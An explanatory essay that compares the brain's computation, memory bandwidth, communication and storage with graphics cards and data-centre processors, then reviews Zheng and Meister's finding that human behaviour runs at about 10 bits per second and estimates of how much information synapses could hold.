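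Suppose one of these processors ran a model with 10^14 synapses and used one byte for each. The chip could not hold that much data, but even if it could, reading every synapse once at 10^12 bytes per second would take 100 seconds. In that time its arithmetic units could perform 10^17 operations, or 1,000 per synapse. If the model needed only one operation per synapse, the units would be idle 99.9 percent of the time.

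A program could save time by reading a synapse only when a spike arrives. At Carlsmith's firing rates, it would then have to fetch 10^13 to 10^14 bytes per second, which is 10 to 100 times the most the processor can fetch. Updating every synapse every millisecond would require fetching 10^17 bytes per second, or 100,000 times its limit.

A commenter on *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* attributed this imbalance to geometry. The number of arithmetic units on a flat chip grows with its area, but the number of outside connections grows only with the length of its edge. Doubling a chip's width and length therefore quadruples the units but only doubles the connections. A brain largely avoids the problem because its synapses both store information and process signals. Cannell puts the ratio of computation to memory access in such a design at about one to one.

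### One graphics card or hundreds

Byrnes's claim that a single gaming computer would probably be enough for human-level AI therefore depends on memory as well as arithmetic. He had in mind a computer with an RTX 4090, a graphics card that performs about 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s and fetches about 10^12 bytes per second from memory.

A commenter on his post accepted his figure of 10^14 synaptic spikes per second but thought that a simulation would need about 100 of these cards. The card reaches its full speed only when it multiplies large, dense tables of numbers together. Most possible connections between neurons don't exist, so a dense table of the brain's connections would consist mostly of zeros. The commenter estimated that including the zeros would raise the number of entries to at least 10^15, and that updating them 100 times a second would take 10^17 FLOP/s. Even without the zeros, the card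 would have to fetch about one byte per operation, or 10^14 bytes per second, which is 100 times its bandwidth.

A hundred RTX 4090s would still not have enough memory for a model of 10^14 synapses. The table below shows how many the model would need if each synapse took up one byte and received one spike a second, and each spike required one FLOP and one byte of memory traffic.

| Resource | Needed by the model | Supplied by one card | Cards needed |
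|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10^14 FLOP/s | 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s | About 1 |
| Memory bandwidth | 10^14 bytes/s | 10^12 bytes/s | 100 |
| Memory | 10^14 bytes | 2.4×10^10 bytes | About 4,200 |

The computer engineer who disagreed with Byrnes about synapses made a similar calculation for data-centre processors, which have more memory. He multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 1,000 updates a second, and got 6.8×10^16 operations per second. Seventeen of Nvidia's H100 processors could do this at full speed, but he allowed for 48 because they would run slower in practice. Those 48 processors hold only 3.84 terabytes, about 5 percent of the 68 terabytes needed to store the synapses at one byte each. He therefore multiplied the number of processors by 20, to 960, and put the cost of the whole system at perhaps 50 million dollars.

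Byrnes thought a computer would not need to store the synapses. He estimated that an adult brain has learned no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, which the card could read through 100 times a second. It probably would not need to, because most memories seem to be dormant at any moment. For example, if a friend asks whether a painting reminds you of anything, you may think of nothing until she mentions a silly drawing she made of you in school. You would not have needed the hint if you had checked every memory against the painting. In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes. The card could read that much ten times a second but could not hold it in its own memory. He said his conclusion already allowed for errors of this size.

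The commenter who wanted 100 cards agreed that the brain may hold far less information than its synapses could store, but argued that simulating it would take no less computation, because compact storage takes more computation to use. For example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but it has to use all its parameters (the adjustable numbers it has learned) to look up a single point. A table or tree takes up more space but lets a program go almost directly to that point. On this view, the brain's many synapses reduce the computation it has to do, and compressing them would lose that benefit. In *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his online comments, Cannell wrote that networks can also save space by reusing the same parameters in many places, which works well for physical regularities, since they recur everywhere, but less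 well for language and facts.

Byrnes tested the idea by comparing the brain with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which has 175 billion parameters. If the brain's larger network saves work, the brain should need less arithmetic than GPT-3 for a similar amount of thinking. Byrnes assumed that a tenth of the cortex does roughly what GPT-3 does, and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds. At 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole cortex, a thought would take 3×10^12 FLOP. He estimated that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes about 3×10^11 FLOP, so the brain would use ten times as much arithmetic. The commenter put the double pass at nearly 8×10^11 FLOP and thought that the brain might run at only 10^13 FLOP/s, in which case a thought would take 3×10^11 FLOP, less than GPT-3 uses. The uncertainty in these numbers is larger than the difference between them, and nobody knows whether one pass through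 GPT-3 is equivalent to a thought.

So the comparison does not settle whether a computer could do the brain's work with a much smaller store of numbers. The engineer also weakened his own case for 68 terabytes by saying that programmers would probably find something better than a copy of the brain, just as aircraft designers never needed flapping wings. His calculation is best read as an estimate of what one kind of copy would need. But a machine can have enough FLOP/s for such a copy and still have far too little bandwidth or memory. By the commenter's estimate, even without the zeros, a single RTX 4090 would have a hundredth of the bandwidth it needed. The engineer's 48 processors would have about a twentieth of the memory they needed.

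A 2005 simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich was also short of memory. It modeled 10^11 neurons and almost 10^15 synapses on a cluster of 27 processors. Storing the synapses' strengths at one byte each would have taken about 1,000 terabytes, far more than the cluster had, so the program recalculated the connections each time it needed them. One second of simulated activity took 50 days, about 4 million times as long as in a brain. Part of that time was spent on recalculation that a machine with more memory would not have needed, so the number of operations depended on the computer as well as the model.

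### Sending signals between parts

A large computer also has to move data between its processors. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measured this with traversed edges per second, or TEPS. A graph is a set of points joined by links, called edges. The Graph 500 benchmark has a computer build a huge random graph, choose 64 starting points, and follow the edges outwards from each one. The score is the number of edges it follows per second. The test involves little arithmetic but a lot of communication, because neighbouring points are often stored in different parts of the machine's memory or on different processors.

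A brain can't run the benchmark, but it is a network in which signals travel along links, so AI Impacts counted each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversed edge. It multiplied 1.8 to 3.2×10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, which gives 0.18 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS. The top-scoring computer in November 2014, the supercomputer Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 2.3×10^13 TEPS. That is just above the bottom of the brain's range, and the top is nearly 30 times higher. Yet in 2012 Sequoia had performed about 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s on the standard arithmetic test, 16 times the common figure for the brain, so whether it had matched a brain depended on which score one used.

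The FLOP/s and TEPS (traversed edges per second) estimates share a weakness, since both count spikes at synapses. AI Impacts argued that TEPS is easier to estimate because it avoids the question of how much computation a spike represents. The TEPS approach relies instead on the assumption that following a link in a computer does the same job as sending a spike. If the exact timing of a spike carries information, a spike conveys more than a traversed link. AI Impacts expected the difference to be small, because doubling the number of distinguishable moments at which a neuron can fire adds only one bit to each spike.

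The brain's network also differs from the benchmark's. Each neuron has about 3,600 to 6,400 connections, counting incoming and outgoing ones, while a point in the benchmark has about 32. AI Impacts thought this would make little difference, because the time a search takes depends mainly on the total number of links. If most of the brain's connections are short, a computer that kept neighbouring neurons on the same processor would handle the brain's network more easily than a random one. However, the estimate leaves out communication inside neurons, which could make it too low.

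The brain seems to use much more energy for communication than for computation. AI Impacts estimated that at least 10 percent of the brain's energy goes to sending signals. Levy and Calvert (2021) made a more detailed estimate in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. They defined computation as a neuron combining its inputs, and communication as spikes traveling along axons and the release of chemicals at synapses. By their estimate, computation in the cortex uses about 0.1 watts and communication about 3.5 watts. Much of the brain's 20 watts is lost as heat before it can power either, or goes to upkeep and other regions.

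This division between computation and communication matters for estimates based on energy. By Landauer's principle, 20 watts could power at most 7×10^21 bit erasures per second, and 0.1 watts only about 3×10^19. The lower limit would apply only to the cortex, and only if communication involves no computation. Byrnes argued for the second condition by pointing out that an axon uses energy all along its length just to move a bit.

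Large brain simulations must handle the same traffic. Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, simulated up to 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. To deliver spikes faster, they designed a two-level routing scheme so that each processor did not have to send its spikes separately to every other one. The simulated neurons were far simpler than those in the mouse simulation, but adding processors would not by itself have removed the need to connect them.

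### Clock speed and the speed of thought

Because transistors switch much faster than neurons fire, some writers conclude that a computer could think much faster than a person. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), a book about the dangers of advanced AI, compares transistors that switch billions of times a second with fast neurons that spike about a hundred times a second. A billion divided by a hundred is 10^7. Yudkowsky and Soares then allow 1,000 transistor operations for the work of one spike and conclude that a machine could run human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than a brain.

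Imitating a neuron may take far more than 1,000 transistors, but many transistors can switch at the same moment, so a more complicated neuron might require more hardware without requiring more time. The time depends on how many steps must happen in sequence. A floating-point multiplication takes around eight ticks of a processor's clock, so more than 100 multiplications can run one after another in 1,000 ticks.

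Ege Erdil objected in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that a clock tick is much shorter than any useful step in an AI system. On the A100, an Nvidia data-centre processor, reading from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Because of these and other delays, the chip needs at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, to multiply two matrices (tables of numbers), however small. Multiplying matrices large enough to use most of the chip's arithmetic units takes about 100 microseconds.

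A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token might require 100 layers, with two matrix multiplications in each, and each layer depends on the previous layer's result. The 200 multiplications run in sequence and take 20 milliseconds at 100 microseconds each, so the model can produce about 50 tokens per second for one user. The processor can serve many users in the same 20 milliseconds, but this raises total throughput without making any one answer arrive sooner.

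Erdil's 20-millisecond delay can be reduced. At 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, the same chain would take less than a millisecond, though most of the chip's arithmetic units would be idle. Hardware can also reduce the delay. In August 2024 the chipmaker Cerebras, whose processors keep a model's parameters close to the arithmetic units, reported 450 tokens per second from a model with 70 billion parameters.

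A commenter on Erdil's post, who works on AI hardware, thought that special-purpose chips could go much further. He proposed giving every parameter of a 175-billion-parameter model its own arithmetic unit, so the machine would never have to fetch parameters from memory. He calculated that this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100 and run a million or more times faster than the brain. Erdil answered that a single chip with 10^15 such units would cover about 2 square kilometres. Light takes about 3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so the whole chip could not share a clock faster than 300 kilohertz. The commenter replied that he would divide the units among thousands of smaller chips, each with its own clock, and have each group of chips compute one layer.

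That answers the point about a common clock, but a signal still has to pass through the layers in order. The commenter allowed ten ticks for each of 187 layers and compared the total with a human reaction time of about 0.3 seconds. To be a million times faster than a person, his chips would need to run at 6.25 gigahertz. At the H100's 1.755 gigahertz, they would be about 280,000 times faster, far more than the 10,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares claim. The estimate assumes, however, that a network with 187 layers can do whatever a person does in that 0.3 seconds. The commenter expected companies to prefer slower machines that share their arithmetic units, because they produce more value for the same silicon and power.

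Erdil concluded that the AI models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He put the brain at 10^15 FLOP/s and a language model at 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP per token, so the brain can do enough arithmetic for 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. But this calculation ignores latency, which he had just shown limits the speed of a single answer. If each transmission across a synapse takes a millisecond, 200 in a row take 0.2 seconds, so a brain that worked through the same number of steps as the model could produce only five tokens per second, a tenth of the A100's speed. The comparison is rough, since a matrix multiplication may do more or less than one round of synaptic transmission, and nobody knows how many rounds a thought takes.

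In the discussion of his post, Erdil pointed out that the gap in speed between computers and people varies greatly with the task. He reckoned that a computer producing 50 tokens per second writes about 20 words per second, while a fast typist manages about one, so the computer is about 20 times faster. At multiplying 32-bit numbers, a computer is at least 10^10 times faster than a person. In 1997, according to Erdil, chess programs on ordinary PCs could match the top human players only if they had orders of magnitude more time for each move than the humans did.

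## Fast neural hardware and slow human behaviour

Words per second are useful for comparing a typist with a language model, but not for comparing typing with solving a puzzle or memorising a pack of cards. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, compared such activities in bits per second. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (*Neuron*, December 2024), they concluded that people act and take in information at about 10 bits per second. They estimated that the senses gather about 10^9 bits per second, a hundred million times that rate.

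A bit of information is not an operation, so this finding does not contradict the estimate of 10^15 operations per second. If both figures are right, the brain performs about 10^14 operations for every bit expressed in behaviour.

### Measuring behaviour in bits

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. The answer to a well-chosen question rules out half of the remaining possibilities, which provides one bit of information. Twenty such answers can identify one thing among 2^20, or about a million. Zheng and Meister reasoned that if the guesser usually wins, the thinker can choose among about a million things in the few seconds allowed. Twenty bits in two seconds would be 10 bits per second, and a slower choice would give a lower rate. Even this estimate may be too high, because people think of some things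 more often than others, and a predictable choice carries less information.

The general measure is Shannon's entropy, H = −Σ p log2 p, where p is the probability of each possible action and the sum runs over all of them. Eight equally likely actions give 3 bits. Two actions with probabilities of 90 and 10 percent give only 0.47 bits, since an observer could usually guess the next one.

To apply this formula to behaviour, a researcher has to decide which actions count as different. Recording a person's fingers in finer detail reveals more distinct movements, so the entropy rises without any obvious limit. Zheng and Meister therefore chose activities with a definite task and counted only the differences that affected the result. They counted which key a typist pressed, for example, but not whether pressing it took 91 or 92 milliseconds, because that doesn't change the text.

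An advanced typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters per second at five characters a word. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English at about 1 bit per character. It would be about 5 bits if all the keys were equally likely, but English is much more predictable. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits per second. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, quotes Meister as explaining that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which is close to 2^10.

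The low information count for each typed letter is reasonable, because typists depend on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when they copy random letters. A random letter carries 4.7 bits, so a typist who slowed to two letters a second would still be working at about 9 bits per second.

Finger movement might limit the typist's speed, so Zheng and Meister looked for a task that separates perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One world record took 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds studying the cube. A cube has about 4.3×10^19 possible arrangements, or roughly 2^65, so the competitor took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Competitors usually divide their time about equally between studying and turning. If their hands were much slower than their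 perception, turning would take most of the time.

Memory contests give similar results, although contestants have to retain the information for longer. One record holder memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, a rate of 4.9 bits per second. Another studied a shuffled pack of cards for 12.74 seconds and recalled its order after a five-minute wait. A pack has about 2^226 possible orders, so the rate was 17.7 bits per second.

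The rates Zheng and Meister list vary more than their headline figure suggests. In experiments where people pressed a key to match whichever lamp lit up, the rate was about 5 bits per second. It was 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech in 17 languages. Zheng and Meister noted that the speech figure still includes much of the redundancy in language, so the true rate is lower. For object recognition, they used a 1956 study in which people saw 16 line drawings for half a second and most could name two. If each name is a choice from 1,000 common nouns, it carries about 10 bits, so two names in half a second give 40 bits per second.

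Other researchers have proposed somewhat higher limits. *Vision* (2025), a paper on how the brain selects what to see, estimates the capacity of the visual bottleneck at about 100 bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews what language does to human thought and cites estimates of up to 40 bits per second for conscious processing and about 52 for cognition. Given these figures, 10 bits per second looks like a rough central value in a range of perhaps 5 to 100, and even a limit of 100 would be tiny compared with the input from the senses.

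### What the senses take in

The figure of 10^9 bits per second comes from the cones, the cells at the back of the eye that provide daylight vision. A cone's voltage can vary over about 100 millivolts, with random noise of about 1 millivolt, so its signal is about 100 times as large as the noise. It can change about 20 times a second. The Shannon-Hartley theorem limits the information such a signal could carry to 20 × log2(100^2), or about 270 bits per second. Together, the 6 million cones in one eye could carry about 1.6×10^9 bits per second.

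This calculation yields a higher figure for the eye than the method used for the typist would. It gives a maximum, which a cone reaches only when the light on it is bright and changes quickly. Neighbouring cones usually receive similar light, so much of what they signal in an ordinary scene is repetition. Zheng and Meister removed most of the repetition from English before counting a typist's bits, but they did not do the same for the eye. They did explain the difference between a channel's capacity and the information it usually carries.

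Measuring further along the visual pathway reduces the gap. At 50 spikes a second and 2 bits per spike, the million nerve fibres that leave each eye could carry 10^8 bits per second. Xie and Alanwar cite a lower estimate of 10^7, which other researchers obtained by recording from guinea pig retinas and scaling up to the number of fibres in a human eye. With an input of 10^7 bits per second and an output of 100, the ratio falls from 10^8 to 10^5, which is still far too large to be explained by measurement error.

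Zheng and Meister also compared a whole person with a single neuron. They assumed that a neuron in the cortex fires a few times a second and transmits about 2 bits per spike, or about 10 bits per second, roughly the same rate as a whole person. At the lower firing rates that Lennie calculated from the brain's energy supply, a neuron would transmit only 0.3 to 2 bits per second, but five to thirty such neurons could still match the person's rate.

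Other animals may show the same contrast between fast neurons and slow behaviour. Zheng and Meister calculated an information rate of 0.62 bits per second from published recordings of a tethered fly turning in response to a moving scene. A single neuron in the fly's visual system carries information about the same kind of motion at about 100 times that rate. The recordings covered only one direction of steering, so the rate may be higher for a fly in free flight.

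### Why the gap is hard to explain

Human behaviour might be slow because neurons are unreliable, so that the brain needs many of them to do the work of one reliable component. Zheng and Meister doubted this because single neurons can be very precise. A fibre in the optic nerve can signal the arrival of a visual feature to within a millisecond, and some neurons deep in a monkey's cortex distinguish two images as well as the monkey itself does. They also found little sign that the brain keeps spare copies of its neurons. In the primate retina, just one neuron of each type covers each point in the visual field, and a small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of that field. However, much of this evidence concerns vision, and the areas involved in planning and decisions might have more duplication.

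Another explanation is that people can work on only one thing at a time. When two tasks compete for attention, a person has to delay the second until part of the first is finished. At a party, people can follow one conversation but not all of them at once. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, though examining many lines in parallel would give them a great advantage. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts at once, each at 10 bits per second. By Zheng and Meister's figures, it would shrink from 10^8 to 10^5.

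Working serially accounts for much of the slowness, which leaves the question of why the brain works serially. Psychologists often say that tasks compete for some limited resource, but Zheng and Meister objected that nobody has identified it. The functions usually attributed to this resource do not seem to need many neurons. One realistic model of simple decisions used only 2,000. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, used 650,000 artificial neurons, about the number of real neurons in a few square millimetres of cortex. A fruit fly manages flight, courtship and fighting with fewer than 200,000 neurons. The human prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning, has about as many neurons as 5,000 flies, yet a person cannot do even a few demanding tasks at once.

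These comparisons are only suggestive, because a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories performs one fixed task, while a person may have to connect any sight with any memory or goal. Two thoughts that used the same memories might interfere with each other even if the brain had many spare neurons. Zheng and Meister's examples show that simple decisions need few neurons, but not how many a flexible thought needs.

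Zheng and Meister suggest that evolution may explain why people follow only one train of thought at a time. The first nervous systems probably steered animals towards food and away from predators. An animal is in only one place and can move in only one direction at a time, so it does not need to follow several routes at once. If abstract thought evolved from the same machinery, it may have inherited this restriction. That would explain how the restriction arose, but not what in the brain's circuits still prevents a second train of thought.

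### The outer and inner brain

Zheng and Meister proposed that the brain works in two modes, which they call the outer brain and the inner brain. The outer brain handles signals from the senses and commands to the muscles, with millions of cells active in parallel. In the primary visual cortex, for example, about 10,000 modules of some 100,000 neurons each analyse different patches of the scene. The inner brain receives a much reduced stream of information, combines it with goals and memories, and decides what to do next. It handles one task at a time but can switch quickly between tasks.

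The reduction probably happens in stages. The retina compresses the signal from the cones by at least a factor of 10. It sends some of its output to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure whose upper layers respond to small patches of the scene, much as the retina does. The lower layers represent possible targets for action, such as where to move the eyes. Most of the remaining reduction is unexplained.

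This division helps explain why the outer brain has so many neurons, since it has a great deal of data to process, but it makes the number in the inner brain harder to explain. The prefrontal cortex has about as many neurons as the primary visual cortex, roughly a billion, and its circuits look similar, yet it seems to process very little information. When researchers record from many neurons there, they often find that two or three variables describe most of the activity.

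The small number of activity patterns found in these experiments may reflect the simple tasks more than the brain. A monkey that moves a lever in only a few directions is unlikely to show more than a few patterns. Ordinary life is more varied, and even making a cup of tea involves about 45 small subtasks, each with its own visual cues and movements. Zheng and Meister suggested that much of the inner brain may be routing machinery that connects the right signals for each subtask. A related idea, which they called very speculative, is that the prefrontal cortex contains thousands of small modules for different subtasks. If either idea is right, counting the variables in a simple experiment would be a poor way to judge how much computation the brain needs.

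In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, a paper on brain implants, Jiang (2026) argued that the low rate looks less strange once we consider the body. A skilled cube solver may make only a few decisions a second, such as which practised sequence of turns to use. The spinal cord, the cerebellum, the sense of touch and the cube's own mechanism handle the rest. Similarly, a few words can call up a great deal that both speakers already know. This helps explain how a slow stream of choices can produce complicated behaviour, but not why the choices come so slowly.

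### Memory, visual detail and the inner life

Some people are said to remember a whole page after a glance, which would require taking in information at a far higher rate. Zheng and Meister replied that anyone who could do this would easily win memory contests, and that the champions do not come close. The best evidence against their view is a 1970 report of a woman who could combine two patterns of random dots seen on different days. Each pattern had 10,000 dots and she looked at it for two minutes, so she would have had to absorb about 80 bits per second. No one seems to have repeated the result. Zheng and Meister also considered an artist who draws cities from memory after a helicopter flight. If he had correctly placed 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have learned 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or about 4 bits per second.

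A second objection is that people seem to see a whole scene in rich detail. Zheng and Meister called this an illusion. Sharp vision covers only a few degrees around the point where the eyes are looking, and people assume the rest is equally sharp because it becomes so whenever they look at it. Anyone can check this by staring at one letter on a page and trying to read words further along the line. People also remember surprisingly little of a room after they close their eyes. These tests show how little people can report and retain, but not that the visual system ignores the rest. In Zheng and Meister's own account, the outer brain processes much more than a person can report.

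The brain might also learn from images that never reach awareness. Zheng and Meister tested this idea against experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Allowing for head movements, the kittens saw lines with orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. A brain that adapted perfectly would have learned only log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. Zheng and Meister argued that other visual statistics can't add much, because they are roughly the same across the visual field and the brain doesn't have to learn them separately for each part.

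This reply is weaker than the others because the kittens' surroundings contained very little to learn, so we can't infer from them how much could be learned in a richer environment. Zheng and Meister accepted that unconscious learning could bypass the limit, but said nobody had convincingly proposed how. The question also matters for estimates of storage, because they used the rate of 10 bits per second to calculate an upper limit on how much a person could learn in a lifetime.

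Many people feel that they think much faster than they can speak or type. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants. Zheng and Meister predicted that a person connected directly to a computer would still communicate at about 10 bits per second. The implants they reviewed were slower. One from 2021 decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and one from 2023 decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, about half a fast typist's speed. These implants were designed to restore lost abilities, so they do not test the limit in healthy people. Jiang expected better implants to bring real gains at first and smaller ones later, as the user's choices became the slowest step. He left open whether the brain contains a faster stream of plans that existing experiments cannot detect.

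### The objection from movement

Neuroscientists have challenged the claim most directly over the control of movement. Britton Sauerbrei of Case Western Reserve University told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He said that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". In 2025 he and a colleague, Pruszynski, published the comment *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* in *Nature Neuroscience*. According to Xie and Alanwar, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accepted the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement.

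Paradromics, another maker of brain implants, offers a rough calculation of how much information movement might involve. If the body has 14 main groups of joints, each of which can be in any of 10 positions, describing one posture takes 14 × log2(10), or about 46.5 bits, and describing ten postures a second takes about 465 bits per second. This probably overstates the information, as counting keys does for a typist, because joints move together and each posture is largely predictable from the one before. But ten positions per group is very coarse, and a person who trips may need much finer control to stay upright.

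Zheng and Meister's survey included movement. In one set of experiments, people moved their forearms between targets as fast as they could and reached 10 to 12 bits per second. But the researchers scored only whether the arm reached the target. They did not count the many corrections that steadied the arm along the way, just as the exact force of a keystroke does not count in typing.

The two sides may disagree less than the comment's title suggests, because Zheng and Meister assigned the muscles to the fast outer brain. Sauerbrei's objection mainly weakens their broader claim that humans have a throughput of 10 bits per second. The figure is much better supported as a limit on deliberate choices and on what people can report or remember. This is the part of behaviour most relevant to scientific thinking.

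### How much computation a bit can take

A low rate of output does not mean that the brain's other activity is wasted. If a chess position offers 32 legal moves, naming one takes at most 5 bits. A beginner's blunder and a grandmaster's winning move can each take 5 bits, so the number of bits does not reflect the analysis behind the better move, even if the grandmaster spent half an hour comparing lines of play.

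In image recognition, where the amount of computation is known, a short output can also require a great deal of it. Zheng and Meister pointed out that AlexNet turned an image of 1.2 million bits into a label of 10 bits. EfficientNet-B2 also produces a 10-bit label, using about 10^8 FLOP per bit of output. Much of that arithmetic goes into finding out which details of the image to ignore, so the short label is no reason to think the network could do without nearly all of it.

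A high output rate does not require much computation. A computer playing a recorded film sends millions of bits per second to its screen but makes very few decisions. Two systems can also reach the same answer with very different amounts of computation, as a person and a computer do when they multiply. Some of the brain's 10^14 operations per bit of output may therefore be unnecessary, but its output rate of 10 bits per second cannot show how many.

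The finding partly supports the argument that something other than throughput limits thought. It shows that a brain can perform an enormous number of operations while making only a few deliberate choices a second. But the argument also depends on an insight taking few operations, which the finding does not show. For example, at 1 bit per character, a one-page theory of 3,000 characters contains about 3,000 bits. A fast typist could copy it in five minutes, even if its author had needed years to find it.

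## Whether a brain would fit on a hard drive

People who claim that a brain would fit on a hard drive may mean every state its synapses could be in, the information its owner has learned, or a record detailed enough to recreate that one person. The sizes range from less than a gigabyte (10^9 bytes) to more than a billion terabytes (10^21 bytes).

| What is counted | Approximate size | 20-terabyte drives needed |
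|---|---|---|
| What a person has learned | 0.1 to 100 gigabytes | 1 |
| Strengths the synapses could have | 60 terabytes | 3 |
| Which neurons the synapses could join | 350 terabytes | 18 |
| Microscope images of the whole brain | 1.7 billion terabytes | 85 million |

### What the synapses could hold

Neuroscientists generally think the brain stores memories mainly in the strengths of its synapses. A synapse with 32 distinguishable strengths could store log2 32, or 5, bits. But strength varies continuously, so the number of distinguishable strengths depends on how precisely the brain can set them.

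Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured this precision by comparing synapses with the same history. An axon sometimes forms two synapses on the same dendrite, and both then receive the same spikes and are exposed to the same activity in the receiving cell. If experience sets the strength of a synapse precisely, the two should be equally strong, and any difference between them shows how imprecise the process is.

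Bartol and colleagues worked from electron-microscope images of a block of rat hippocampus, a brain region that helps to form new memories. The block measured 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) and contained 287 complete spines, the small knobs on dendrites where these synapses sit. The volume of a spine's head is closely related to the strength of its synapse, so the researchers used volume as a stand-in for strength. With spines from two other rats, they had 17 matched pairs. In a typical pair, the standard deviation of the two volumes was 8.3 percent of their mean. Spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites differed by 39 percent on the same measure, and were no more alike than spines paired at random.

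The largest spine head had 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues asked how many sizes would fit into that range if an observer had to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 percent of the time, a common threshold in experiments on perception. With an error of 8.3 percent, each size has to be about 1.17 times the one below it. About 26 such steps cover a factor of 60, and 26 sizes correspond to log2 26, or 4.7, bits. A stricter threshold of 76 percent gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

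A receiving neuron can't get 4.7 bits from a single spike, because many spikes produce no response. Setting a synapse's size this precisely also takes time. If one spike in ten triggers a release of chemicals, the synapse has to average over about 1,300 spikes, which takes 22 minutes at one spike a second.

Some of the same researchers later sorted the spines from the same block into non-overlapping bins. *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 distinguishable sizes, with a standard error of about 5. That gives 4.59 bits if every size is equally common and 4.1 bits at the observed frequencies. Since both analyses use the same tissue, their agreement supports the method more than applying the result to every synapse in a human brain.

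If each synapse stores 4.7 bits, 10^14 synapses could hold 4.7×10^14 bits, or 59 terabytes. Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* uses 5 bits, which gives 62.5 terabytes, and rounds this down to 50. With 10^15 synapses, the total would be ten times as large. Adding a few bits for each neuron's properties would barely change the total, because the brain has only about one neuron for every thousand synapses.

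Writers sometimes misquote these numbers. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, a paper on how much computing a civilisation's energy could support, Sharma (2026) cites Bartol and colleagues for 4.7 distinguishable states per synapse, but they reported 26 states, or 4.7 bits. Sharma puts the brain's memory at 10^15 bytes, or 1,000 terabytes. A synapse with 4.7 states would hold only 2.2 bits, so even 10^15 synapses would hold no more than 280 terabytes. Sharma offered the 1,000-terabyte figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the paper's main results do not depend on it.

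A synapse could also store information in which neurons it connects. *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference* gives this capacity as H(ρ) = −ρ log2 ρ − (1 − ρ) log2(1 − ρ) bits per possible connection, where ρ is the fraction of possible connections between two groups of neurons that exist. Between two parts of the mouse hippocampus, ρ is about 6 percent, which gives 0.33 bits per possible connection, or 5.5 bits per actual one. That is slightly more than the 4.7 bits stored in the connection's strength.

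For a whole brain with 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses, the formula gives a much larger number. Only about one possible connection in 10^8 exists, so the choice of connections could carry 28 bits per synapse, or 350 terabytes in total. This assumes that any neuron could connect to any other. A real axon reaches only some parts of the brain, so the true figure must be lower.

Zheng and Meister call the total for synaptic strengths a vast overestimate because it assumes that every combination of strengths would produce a working brain. A page can hold any sequence of 3,000 letters, but hardly any of those sequences are readable English. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that only an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could reach the simple upper bounds. A brain has to retrieve its memories through the firing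 of its neurons, so the more useful measure is how much a network can store and still recall reliably.

The information in separate synapses may not simply add up either. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities*, a theoretical study of one kind of memory network, reports that several synapses together can carry more information about the stored data than the sum of what each carries alone, an effect called synergy. Synergy can't raise the upper limit, because the number of combined states stays the same, but it does make single synapses a poor guide to what a network has stored.

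### What a person could have learned

Estimating how much information gets into the brain gives a much smaller number. Zheng and Meister consider two routes, the genes and the senses. The human genome has about 3×10^9 bases (its chemical letters). There are four kinds of base, so each carries 2 bits and the whole genome carries 6×10^9 bits, or at most 0.8 gigabytes. This limit is generous because it assumes that every base independently affects the brain's wiring, although only a small fraction of bases encode genes and the brain does not use all of those genes.

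"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" uses a rate of 10 bits per second, based on memory contests and other tasks, to estimate how much information a person acquires through the senses. A hundred years is about 3.2×10^9 seconds, so a person who never slept and never forgot anything would acquire 3.2×10^10 bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. Adding the genome brings the total to about 5 gigabytes, which would fit on a thumb drive and is a ten-thousandth of the paper's estimate of what the synapses could hold.

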